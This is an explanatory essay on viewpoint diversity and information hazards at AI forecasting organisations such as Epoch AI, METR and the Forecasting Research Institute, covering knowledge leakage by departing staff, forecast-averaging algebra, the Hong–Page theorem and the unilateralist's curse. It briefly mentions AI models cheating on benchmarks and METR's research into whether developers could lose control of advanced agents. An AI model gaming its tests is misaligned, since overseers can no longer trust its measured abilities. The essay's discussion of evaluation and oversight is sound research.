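# Viewpoint diversity and information hazards in AI forecasting organisations

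## What AI forecasting organisations do and what their staff learn

An AI forecasting organisation measures or predicts progress in artificial intelligence so that other people can use the results. Groups that test AI models do closely related work. These organisations may forecast better if their staff hold different beliefs about AI's pace, risks and benefits. This viewpoint diversity, which is distinct from demographic diversity, may also have a downside. In April 2025 employees of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, founded Mechanize, a start-up that makes data for training AI systems to do people's jobs. Critics said that staff who thought AI safe were taking what they had learned to a company that speeds AI up. The case raises the questions of whether an AI forecasting organisation should want staff who disagree about the dangers of AI, and what it can do about the knowledge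 they take with them when they leave. People who study AI also disagree about whether faster progress is harmful, and those who think it beneficial may see no reason to prevent staff from using their knowledge to speed it up.

### What the organisations produce, and for whom

Epoch AI works mostly from public evidence. Volunteers started it in 2021 by collecting data on machine learning models. Its staff now keep databases of chips, data centres, investment and training compute (the amount of calculation used to make a model), according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter is doubling every nine months, and that 72% of global capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States.

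Staff also run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They combine the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. They also write some benchmarks themselves, including FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned.

Most of this is free to read. Some users also pay for private reports, consultations or tests. The client list in Epoch AI's *Funders* includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the EU AI Office, the British government and the investment firm Bridgewater. Donors supply most of the money. The largest, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gave $22.7 million in October 2026.

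METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that, for its first Frontier Risk Report, staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how those companies use them. METR publishes for the public, governments and AI companies. It takes no money from AI companies but uses free model access that they provide.

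The third example, the Forecasting Research Institute, mostly collects forecasts from people. Its *About FRI* describes panels of experts and skilled forecasters who put probabilities on AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk, along with forecasts of what would happen if a government adopted a given policy. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for studying forecasting accuracy. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey whose respondents include AI scientists and industry leaders. In September 2026 it added a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes how several models search the web each week and submit probabilities of catastrophe with their reasons.

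The three organisations hold different views of AI. METR's mission starts from the possibility that humanity loses control of AI systems. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, writes in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that its staff are split on whether advancing AI will benefit society and that the organisation is "decidedly neutral". He adds that it will continue to pursue projects that advance or slow AI, as long as their main purpose is public understanding. This neutrality affects what counts as knowledge leakage, which means the use of knowledge gained in one organisation for purposes that the organisation or its funders oppose, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. When an employer is neutral about AI progress, it is hard to call a former employee's capability work (work whose main effect is to make AI systems more able) a betrayal of the employer, though it may still go against what a funder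 wanted.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Published data is the simplest case. When Epoch AI posts a chart of chip shipments, it chooses to make that data available to everyone, including AI companies. An employee who later leaves for one of those companies gives it no published data that it couldn't already download.

Unpublished craft is the practical skill needed to do the work. Someone who has built a hard benchmark knows which problems current models can't solve but have answers a computer can check, how many draft questions fail review, and how models cheat. Little of this appears in the finished paper, mostly because nobody thinks to write it down.

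METR's recent work shows how much confidential information outsiders can learn from an AI company. A small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) states that the team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main published estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. The METR researchers have read the evidence behind this estimate, but most of it is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of what the team found most informative,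 to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Strategic knowledge is knowledge of which bottlenecks, methods or markets matter most in AI. Epoch AI's staff study what could stop AI from scaling up, and Sevilla says they turned early to data scarcity and inference scaling (getting better answers by letting a model compute for longer) because they had an "opinionated view" of which questions matter. They publish their conclusions, but their ranking of what matters most, the ideas that did not work out and their sense of what worries clients stay inside the organisation, at least for a while. Investors will pay for some of this knowledge. In 2025, Sequoia Capital Global Equities commissioned Epoch AI to research how reinforcement learning scales.

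Contracts work well for things that can be listed, but badly for craft and strategic knowledge. A confidentiality agreement can name an unreleased model's scores or a company's training methods, and an employer can claim ownership of code, datasets and unpublished test questions. But courts in the United States and England generally let departing employees use the general skill and knowledge they gained on the job, though not the employer's trade secrets. A feel for what makes a good benchmark mostly counts as general skill and knowledge.

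Staff can reveal or act on confidential information without repeating it. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". The policy lists forecasting on public prediction markets as an easy slip when staff may have inside knowledge of the topic. A probability alone can reveal a secret if people know that the forecaster has seen something relevant. Another slip is confirming that METR does *not* have access to a model, since that lets a listener work out the rest by elimination. Former employees who never repeat a protected fact will still bet, hire and choose projects in light of what they saw.

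METR guards information about companies far more tightly than its own methods, which makes sense because it needs companies to trust it. Most of its staff can see the methods, and it eventually publishes many of them. The methods may still be more useful for staff to learn, because the skill of writing tasks that are hard to cheat on probably stays useful for years, while an unreleased model's score is out of date within months.

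Confidentiality also limits what the public learns. Sevilla wrote in 2025 that Epoch AI was considering testing models before release but worried that non-disclosure agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned. METR has accepted confidentiality in exchange for access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the arrangement as "employee-like access", in which the evaluators see material that the company will not publish, such as compute and training information, and share their reasoned conclusions.

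### How a benchmark becomes training material

Skill in building tests is worth money to AI developers because tests and training tasks are built in much the same way. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, a program grades the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An RL environment is a simulated task with automatic grading, used for this kind of training or for testing. A benchmark with automatic grading already includes a task and a grader, so its scores can be used to train a model as well as to evaluate it.

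MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR and Epoch AI built together, shows the overlap between measuring AI models and training them. The agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the source code. A grader can run the copy and the original on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Anyone who can produce such tasks in bulk, with graders that a model cannot fool, can also produce training material.

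If a benchmark's questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model may recall them, and its score rises without any matching rise in ability. Evaluators call this measurement defect contamination. If developers instead train the model on many new tasks of the same type, it may really improve at them, which is capability work. Keeping the questions secret guards against contamination but does little to prevent capability work, because developers can start from the idea for the tasks alone.

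The Forecasting Research Institute avoids contamination in ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasting, by asking about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. As Epoch AI explains, this means no training data can contain the answers. Once the outcomes are known, a developer could train on the old questions, which then come with answers and a scoring rule.

The overlap is limited because a benchmark can work with a few hundred careful questions, while training usually takes far more tasks, each made at a much lower cost. An evaluator who joins an environment company therefore has a head start, but most of the product still has to be built.

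### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Five of the types he lists are relevant to AI forecasting, though many others, such as film spoilers, are not.

- A *data hazard* lies in specific details. Bostrom's examples include the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen; the nearest match here is a company's training recipe.
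- An *idea hazard* needs no details. Learning that a rival's method works at all can save a developer months of doubt.
- An *attention hazard* comes from pointing at something already known. A public chart of the main bottleneck in AI tells engineers where to push.
- A *development hazard* arises when progress in a field gives people greater powers, with bad consequences.
- An *intellectual property hazard* is a firm's risk that competitors will obtain its secrets.

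The last two are easy to confuse. Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions was that the material could accelerate other developers. A company might give that reason because it worried about the dangers of a faster race or because it wanted to protect its lead. An outsider cannot tell from the wording which concern motivated Anthropic, and both may have.

The criticism of Mechanize is about development hazard, and it rests on the disputed premise that faster AI progress is bad. Someone who expects faster AI to cure diseases and raise incomes will say that spreading the information did good. Bostrom's terms are useful for describing what might be dangerous about a benchmark or a forecast, but they cannot settle that dispute. Withholding information also has drawbacks. Sevilla points out that, by default, most knowledge about AI stays with a few people who work closely on the technology,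 while policymakers and journalists get a late and partial view.

### Two kinds of skeptic

"AI skeptic" can mean someone who doubts that AI will advance quickly or someone who doubts that it is dangerous. Some people hold only one of these doubts. For example, one researcher might expect AI to outdo the best humans within a few years and to be quite safe, while another might expect slow progress but still fear its consequences. Others hold both doubts, and plenty of people hold neither.

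LEAP's ninth survey, which ran in May and June 2026, separated the two questions. The institute asked for the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists answered once for a world of slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant, and once for a world where by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

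| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Someone who accepts these figures and is certain of rapid progress still thinks it 90% likely that no such catastrophe happens this century. Even so, views on speed affect estimates of risk. Suppose these two worlds are the only possible ones, and two colleagues both accept the table. The first gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and so puts the risk by 2100 at 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. The second gives it a 90% chance and arrives at 9.2%. Their risk estimates differ more than threefold only because they disagree about speed. Speed is therefore their crux, the question whose answer would change a disputant's view on the main dispute. Two other colleagues might agree on speed but disagree about whether people can keep advanced AI under control.

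The critics of Mechanize had in mind people who expect fast AI progress but are skeptical of its risks, since capability work looks both lucrative and harmless to them. But people who fear AI also work at AI companies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, as having put the chance of human extinction in the next few decades at 25%.

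### Scoring a forecast

To test whether disagreement improves forecasts, researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The median LEAP expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would, by 2028, restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The forecast's Brier score, where lower is better, will be (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625 if that happens and (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625 if it does not. A forecaster who really believes 25% should therefore expect a score of 0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625 = 0.1875. Announcing 5% to look bold would worsen the expected score to 0.2275, and hedging at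 50% would worsen it to 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, which is the main reason researchers like the measure.

A single question reveals little about a forecaster's accuracy, because an event with a 25% chance should happen one time in four. Forecasts of rare events are even harder to judge. The table includes two forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 1% and 0.08%. If none happens by then, they will score 0.0001 and 0.00000064. That difference would be negligible in any average over ordinary questions, although one forecaster thought a catastrophe more than twelve times as likely as the other did. The Brier score can show fairly soon who was right about the speed of AI, but it may take decades to distinguish the skeptics from the worried on catastrophic risk.

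## Theory: disagreement improves averages and makes lone action more likely

The Brier score is a squared error, and an exact formula gives the amount by which averaging differing forecasts reduces that error. People often cite this formula to argue for diverse teams. A second result, the unilateralist's curse, shows that when opinions in a group differ, somebody is likely to act on a bad idea. Both results follow from short algebra, so the dispute is over how well their assumptions fit real organisations.

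### The gain from averaging

Suppose several forecasters predict a quantity whose true value is θ. Forecaster i predicts xᵢ, and c is the average forecast. Each forecaster's error has two parts:

xᵢ − θ = (xᵢ − c) + (c − θ)

Square both sides and average over the forecasters. The cross term contains the average of (xᵢ − c), which is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. Rearranging what remains gives

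squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose four people predict the best score, in percent, that any AI model will reach on a new benchmark by the end of the year. They answer 60, 60, 60 and 20, and the score turns out to be 40. Each forecast is off by 20 points, so the average squared error is 400. The average forecast is 50, and the variance of the forecasts around it is (100 + 100 + 100 + 900)/4 = 300. The squared error of the average forecast is therefore 400 − 300 = 100, which means it is off by 10 points, half as much as each individual forecast.

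The formula also works for probabilities, with θ equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score of a group's average forecast is therefore never worse than the average of its members' scores, though it can be worse than the best member's score.

More disagreement doesn't necessarily mean less error. Romaniega (2023) explains in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that both terms on the right depend on the same forecasts, so changing one usually changes the other. If the dissenter in the example guesses 100 instead of 20, the variance is still 300, but the average squared error rises to 1,200 and the squared error of the average rises to 900, compared with 400 if the fourth person had agreed with the others. The guess of 20 reduced the error because the majority had guessed too high and the dissent pulled the average down.

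Romaniega quotes a lecture in which Scott Page, a social scientist who popularised the formula, wrongly said that a crowd can go badly wrong only if its diversity is small. But Romaniega also quotes a book in which Page warns against picking a team for maximum diversity, because such a team must also have a high average error.

### When a newcomer helps

An employer has to choose people before the outcomes are known. Suppose an organisation has n members who think so much alike that they share a single error, b, on every question. A newcomer has error s. The new average has error (nb + s)/(n + 1), and it beats the old one in expectation when

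E[(nb + s)²] < (n + 1)²E[b²]

where E means the average over many questions. Multiplying out and cancelling n²E[b²] leaves

2nE[bs] + E[s²] < (2n + 1)E[b²]

The term E[bs] is positive if the newcomer tends to err in the same direction as the group. If the errors are uncorrelated it is zero, and a newcomer to a group of four helps as long as their mean squared error is less than nine times the group's. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the newcomer must be more accurate than the group. Solving the inequality for the cases between gives these limits for a group of four:

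| Correlation between the newcomer's errors and the group's | Newcomer's mean squared error must be below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 times the group's |
| 0.25 | 4.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2.6 times |
| 0.75 | 1.5 times |
| 1 | the group's own |

Correlation here includes any bias that the newcomer shares with the group, such as a habit of expecting everything too early.

The limit is as high as nine because four people who share an error are no more accurate together than one of them alone. A team whose members already disagree gains less from adding another dissenter. The same algebra holds for any group if b stands for the error of the group's existing average. If the four members were equally accurate and had independent errors, their average would have a quarter of one member's mean squared error, and the limit for an uncorrelated newcomer would fall to 9/4, or 2.25, times a typical member's mean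 squared error.

A plain average also makes poor use of a lone dissenter. If the newcomer is as accurate as the four like-minded members and the errors are uncorrelated, averaging all five cuts the mean squared error to 17/25, or 68%, of its previous level. Counting the four as one forecaster, so that the newcomer gets half the weight, cuts it to 50%. With a like-minded staff of twenty, a plain average that includes one newcomer cuts it only to 91%, so an organisation of that size that hires one skeptic about fast AI progress and then takes a plain average of its staff's forecasts loses most of the possible gain.

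An organisation also has to check the condition separately for each kind of question. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous but expects fast progress for the same reasons as their colleagues will make much the same errors about speed. The skeptic's view of risk could improve forecasts of harm, but nobody can estimate E[bs] for catastrophes that have not happened. The case for hiring skeptics about risk therefore has to rest partly on questions that resolve sooner, such as how often AI systems misbehave in use or how governments respond.

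### Group size and the wish to agree

How much accuracy a group should give up for independence depends on its size. Lamberson and Page (2012), in *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, studied groups containing different types of forecaster. Forecasters of the same type are equally accurate, and their errors are more alike than those of forecasters of different types. The most accurate type makes up the majority of the best small group, but the majority of the best large group comes from the type whose members' errors are least alike, even if that type is less accurate.

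This happens because averaging removes only the part of the error that people don't share. If forecasters of one type have unbiased errors with variance v, and any two of them have covariance k, the average of n of them has a mean squared error of k + (v − k)/n. As n grows, only k is left. Let type A have variance 100 and covariance 60, and type B variance 200 and covariance 50, with a covariance of 30 between an A and a B. The mean squared errors are then:

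| Group size | All A | All B | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68 | 80 | 60.8 (3 A, 2 B) |
| 50 | 60.8 | 53 | 44.1 (21 A, 29 B) |

The majority in the best mix changes from A to B when the group has about eleven people. A handful of staff writing a forecast together are in the first row, and should mostly want accurate colleagues, with a minority who think differently. A large survey panel like LEAP is closer to the second row, and can include weaker forecasters if they are independent. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2015) found that in large groups, diversity trades off against accuracy at a constant rate.

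These results describe the best team, but people may not choose to build it. *Informational Diversity and Affinity Bias in Team Growth Dynamics* (Heidari, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) models teams that care about accuracy but dislike disagreement. Candidates arrive one at a time, and a team accepts a candidate only if this lowers the weighted sum of its error and disagreement. Some teams add a few people of the minority type but stop before reaching the most accurate mix. Others, which start out more lopsided, keep adding people of the majority type, because shrinking the minority's share lowers average disagreement. Both outcomes occur in one illustration where disagreement gets only 2.5% of the weight.

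Heidari and colleagues assume that the team knows exactly how much accuracy each candidate would add, but an AI forecasting organisation knows much less. People feel the discomfort of an argument immediately, while the gain in accuracy may take years to show up in the scores, so I expect the real pull towards agreement to be stronger than in the model.

### Shared information and extremizing

The value of agreement between forecasters depends on whether they learned the same things. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Somebody draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Each correctly puts the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. If both saw the same flip, the best combined forecast is still 2/3, but if they saw different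 flips, the coin has landed heads twice and the best combined forecast is 4/5.

The average is 2/3 in both cases, which is too close to 1/2 when the flips are separate. Forecasters often correct for this by extremizing, which means moving the average closer to 0 or 1. One method is to raise the odds to a power. A probability of 2/3 is odds of 2 to 1, and squaring this gives 4 to 1, or a probability of 4/5. The right power is 2 if the two people's evidence is entirely separate and 1 if it is identical, but nobody can tell which case applies from the forecasts alone.

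Extremizing can go wrong when an event is rare. Suppose two people both start from a 1% chance of some disaster, and separate pieces of evidence lead each of them to 5%. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by about 5.2, so together they justify about 22%. A rule that moves the average towards the nearest extreme would push it below 5%. Anyone who extremizes forecasts of AI catastrophe therefore needs to know the probability each forecaster started from, and people who disagree about AI risk often start from different ones.

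People who have the same documents can still differ in the information they use, because they draw on different parts of the documents. *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) tested this idea on probability forecasts from a geopolitical tournament and on 416 students' guesses of the weights of 20 people, all made from the same photographs. In both datasets, methods that treated disagreement as a difference in information beat averages and other methods that treated it as random error.

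Viewpoint diversity also helps in judging how much weight to give agreement, which the averaging formula leaves out. Colleagues who read and discuss the same papers have mostly seen the same evidence, so their agreement should add little confidence. If a skeptic about fast progress and a believer in it reach the same forecast for different reasons, their agreement is better evidence for that forecast.

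### The dispute over Hong and Page's theorem

A better-known argument for diverse teams is about solving problems. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem and a simulation under the slogan "diversity trumps ability". In their model, a problem is a finite list of candidate solutions, each with a value. A solver is a fixed rule that takes one candidate and returns one at least as good. Solvers in a group take turns until none can improve on the current candidate.

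Romaniega gives an example with four candidates and three solvers, two of which are enough to show the idea:

| Starting candidate | Value | Solver 1 returns | Solver 2 returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a |
| b | 0.5 | b | c |
| c | 0.75 | d | c |
| d | 1 | d | d |

Alone, Solver 1 reaches an average value of 0.75 and Solver 2 about 0.69. Together they always reach d. From a, Solver 1 moves to b, Solver 2 then moves to c, and Solver 1 moves to d. A team of two copies of Solver 1 still gets stuck at b and averages 0.75.

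Under Hong and Page's theorem, a large enough random group of problem solvers will beat an equally large group of the best solvers if three conditions hold. Every solver must sometimes fail to find the best solution; for any other solution, some solver must be able to improve on it; and one solver must be better on average than the rest.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem's conclusion does little more than restate its assumptions. Thompson's example has six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six, and by assumption all six together always succeed. The best fifty of 10,000 throws will be fifty copies of the single best solver, which by assumption sometimes fails. An employer can't hire fifty copies of one person, so the theorem has no bearing on choosing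 among applicants. Thompson also found a counterexample to the theorem as published, which is ruled out if no two candidate solutions have the same value.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation without clones, in which 6,840 solvers searched 2,000 points for the highest value. Ten solvers picked at random did better together than the ten best individual solvers. Thompson reproduced this result but attributed it to randomness, which often improves search algorithms. When she made groups as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median random group.

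Page and others replied to Thompson. The philosopher Daniel Singer argued in 2019 that diversity does explain the random groups' success, and that Thompson's test failed because of how it measured diversity. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues found that Hong and Page's result is sensitive to how random the values are, and they advise against interpreting it broadly. Conor Mayo-Wilson defends a modest version, in which Hong and Page showed that choosing the best individuals does not always produce the best team. That seems right, and is about as much as the theorem can support.

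Even this version fits some of an AI forecasting organisation's work better than the rest. The model resembles a search for ways to cheat a benchmark, where one person can carry on from where another gets stuck, but not a choice between two options. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) points out that the theorem's assumptions can't all hold for such a choice, because if every solver sometimes fails, they must all get stuck at the worse option, and nobody can improve on it. The introduction to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) reports that earlier research found diversity more important than ability for estimating quantities, and ability more important for hard technical problems. Forecasting is mostly estimation, while building a good test is a technical problem.

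Hong and Page also assume that all solvers value candidate solutions in the same way. Staff who disagree about whether faster AI progress is good violate this assumption, and their disagreement affects what they do as well as what they predict.

### The unilateralist's curse

An average dilutes one person's mistake. If anyone in a group can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the resulting excess of action the unilateralist's curse. In their model, N people can each take some action whose true value to the world is V\*. Each person's estimate of the value is V\* plus an independent random error, and each acts if the estimate is positive. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is below x. If V\* is negative, the chance that at least one person acts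 is

P = 1 − F(−V\*)^N

Suppose an action's true value is −1, and ten people who could each take it alone estimate that value with normally distributed errors. If the standard deviation of the errors is 0.5, each person has a 2.3% chance of thinking the action good, and the chance that at least one does is about 21%. If the standard deviation is 1, these figures rise to 16% and 82%. If the group instead acted only when the average of the ten estimates was positive, it would take the action less than once in a thousand times, even at the larger standard deviation.

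Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He at first resolved to tell no one, but after war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic bomb project. He later decided that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed, and left the Manhattan Project. Other scientists could have made the same disclosure, and only one needed to.

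The curse also applies to blocking. If any of ten people can veto a project whose true value is +1, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1, somebody will veto it 82% of the time. An organisation that responds to the curse by giving every employee a veto over publication therefore makes it more likely that one person's error will block useful work.

Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. People can share their evidence before deciding, though sharing it may spread an information hazard. They can also require a higher estimated value before acting. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1 and true values average zero, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. Or they can follow a group decision, such as a majority vote, while still disagreeing with it, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". This last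 remedy would allow an AI forecasting organisation to keep the forecasting benefits of disagreement without letting each project's most enthusiastic supporter decide alone whether it goes ahead.

Deciding who votes is harder, because people who think an activity is harmful tend not to learn how to do it, so a vote among those capable of it will favour going ahead. In capability work, for example, a poll of people who can build RL environments would leave out many of those who object to building them. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, note that outsiders included in a wider vote may lack the information they need to judge, and that whether to give them that information may be the question in dispute.

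### Does the curse apply to departing staff?

The calculations above assume that the action is harmful, which is what people dispute about capability work. Someone undecided can instead give equal odds to a true value of +1 and −1, again with ten people whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. If each can act alone, somebody almost always takes the action when it is good, but somebody also takes it 82% of the time when it is bad, for an expected value of about 0.09. Letting one person chosen at random decide gives 0.34, and following the average estimate gives almost 0.5. Pooling judgment is therefore the better policy even for someone with no opinion on whether faster AI is harmful.

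That argument works only if the ten people want the same thing and differ in their estimates of it. A commenter on the forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this objection, arguing that people with different values may have no single V\* to misjudge. One employee may care most about curing diseases sooner and another about avoiding a small chance of extinction. Company founders may also want to get rich, which gives them a reason to act that the model leaves out.

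The essay argues from history that many people who defied their peers did great good, and that fear, loyalty and punishment already discourage others from trying. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a rule of conformity might have done harm in the past, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, probably against the wishes of most people with access to them. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember, and that the curse may have offset excessive deference, which has since weakened. Neither side counts cases, so the historical argument doesn't settle much.

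The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful, since colleagues share evidence and habits of thought. Correlation makes lone action less likely but makes the average less reliable. For ten people, a true value of −1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the chances are:

| Correlation between any two people's errors | At least one person thinks the action good | The average estimate is positive |
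|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 9% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

The table shows both the benefit and the drawback of viewpoint diversity. Hiring people who err independently moves an organisation up the table, which improves its collective judgment but also makes it more likely that somebody acts alone. Which effect matters more depends on how much one person can do alone.

Founding a company takes more than one person. If a founder needs two partners from the same ten people, at least three must think the idea is good. With independent errors and a standard deviation of 1, the chance that the company is founded falls from 82%, when one person is enough, to 20%. Investors are a further check, but a weak one here, because they mostly consider whether a company will make money. A founder can also approach many investors and needs only a few to agree, which brings back some of the curse.

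In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) adds that a market economy relies on entrepreneurs who try things most people think are worthless. Most of them fail, and regulators can restrict harmful products later. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such checks are weak: for small chances of disaster, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies. He puts future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three groups.

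The model fits disclosing a secret much better than founding a company. One employee can reveal an unreleased AI model's training method in a single message, without partners or money, and nobody can undo the disclosure. Changing jobs falls somewhere between the two. It requires only one willing employer, and the companies that would gain most from an evaluator's knowledge have the strongest reason to make an offer.

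## Experiments on diverse groups and on dissent

The averaging formula takes each person's forecast as given. But colleagues talk to each other, which can make each of them more accurate and can also make their errors more alike. Finding out which effect is larger requires experiments. Most of the relevant ones test the value of talking, or of having somebody in the group who disagrees, and very few vary the beliefs people held before they joined.

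### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a four-year forecasting tournament among five university-based groups. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and fellow psychologist Barbara Mellers, was the most accurate. Its volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi's departure as Italy's prime minister, and could update them until each question closed.

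*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments inside the project. The first-year experiment randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups, one for each combination of three training conditions and three ways of working. People got no training, a module on imagining scenarios, or a module on probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events happen and to average several estimates. Each module took about 45 minutes. Some people then forecast alone, some worked alone but saw the distribution of everyone else's forecasts, and the rest joined online teams of up to 25.

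In the second year the researchers kept only the probability module and compared people working alone with people in teams of up to 15. They also put the 60 best forecasters from the first year, the top 2%, into five teams of "superforecasters".

The tournament used a Brier scale from 0 to 2. Halving the second-year averages puts them on the more familiar scale from 0 to 1:

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
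|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| In a team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| In an elite team | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, people in teams scored better than people working alone, by 18% among the untrained and 22% among the trained. Training improved the scores of people working alone by 8%. These raw averages partly reflect which questions forecasters chose to answer, but teamwork and training still helped when Mellers and colleagues compared scores within the same question.

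The team members had some advantages that an ordinary office may lack. The researchers taught them to demand evidence and criticise constructively, and they never had to agree on a single forecast. Mellers told Pharmacy Times, in *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*, that members could discuss their reasons and still submit anonymous forecasts, a kind of teamwork that "protects dissent".

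Teams could still be confidently wrong. In 2011, forecasters estimated the chance that a clash involving government forces would kill someone in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates over time. In December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the halved scale, worse than the 0.655 scored by untrained people working alone. One surprise is weak evidence against teams, but it shows how a group can do worse when its members grow confident together.

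An organisation that publishes a single combined forecast also needs to know how much its members' forecasts vary, because the averaging formula subtracts that variance from their average error. In the middle two weeks, joining a team reduced an untrained person's error by about 0.035. If talking also reduced the standard deviation of the members' forecasts from 25 percentage points to less than about 17, the variance would drop by more than 0.035, and the team's average would be worse than the average of the same number of people working alone. Mellers and colleagues compared individual scores, and that comparison can't rule this out.

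### Why some teams did better

The researchers assigned people to teams at random, but they did not deliberately vary the mix of viewpoints. They chose the elite teams for past accuracy. The volunteers were also fairly alike: 83% were men, 76% were American citizens and all had at least a bachelor's degree. The tournament therefore provides a lot of evidence about teamwork and selecting for skill, but very little about mixing people who see the world differently.

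Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, used data from 982 people in the second and third years to test whether elite teams did well only because their members were good. They compared people who barely qualified for an invitation to an elite team with people who barely missed one. The two groups had almost the same record, so a later gap between them should come from the invitation. The invited people did better the following year by 0.265 standard deviations (standard error 0.035), even counting those who declined.

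This is good evidence that joining an elite team helped. But joining gave members skilled colleagues and a flattering title as well as a place to talk. Superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, according to Mellers and colleagues. Horowitz and colleagues found ordinary teams only slightly more accurate than individuals, a much weaker result than the one from 2014. For an employer, the quality of the colleagues may matter more than teamwork itself.

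Horowitz and colleagues also studied what team members wrote to each other. In elite teams, the most active person typically posted about four times as many comments on a question as the average member. In the other teams, the most active person posted at least eight times the average on about half the questions. Teams in which a larger share of members commented were more accurate, although the benefit levelled off once about 40% of members commented. They call this part of their work observational, so it may be that good forecasters simply have more to say, in which case making everyone comment would achieve little.

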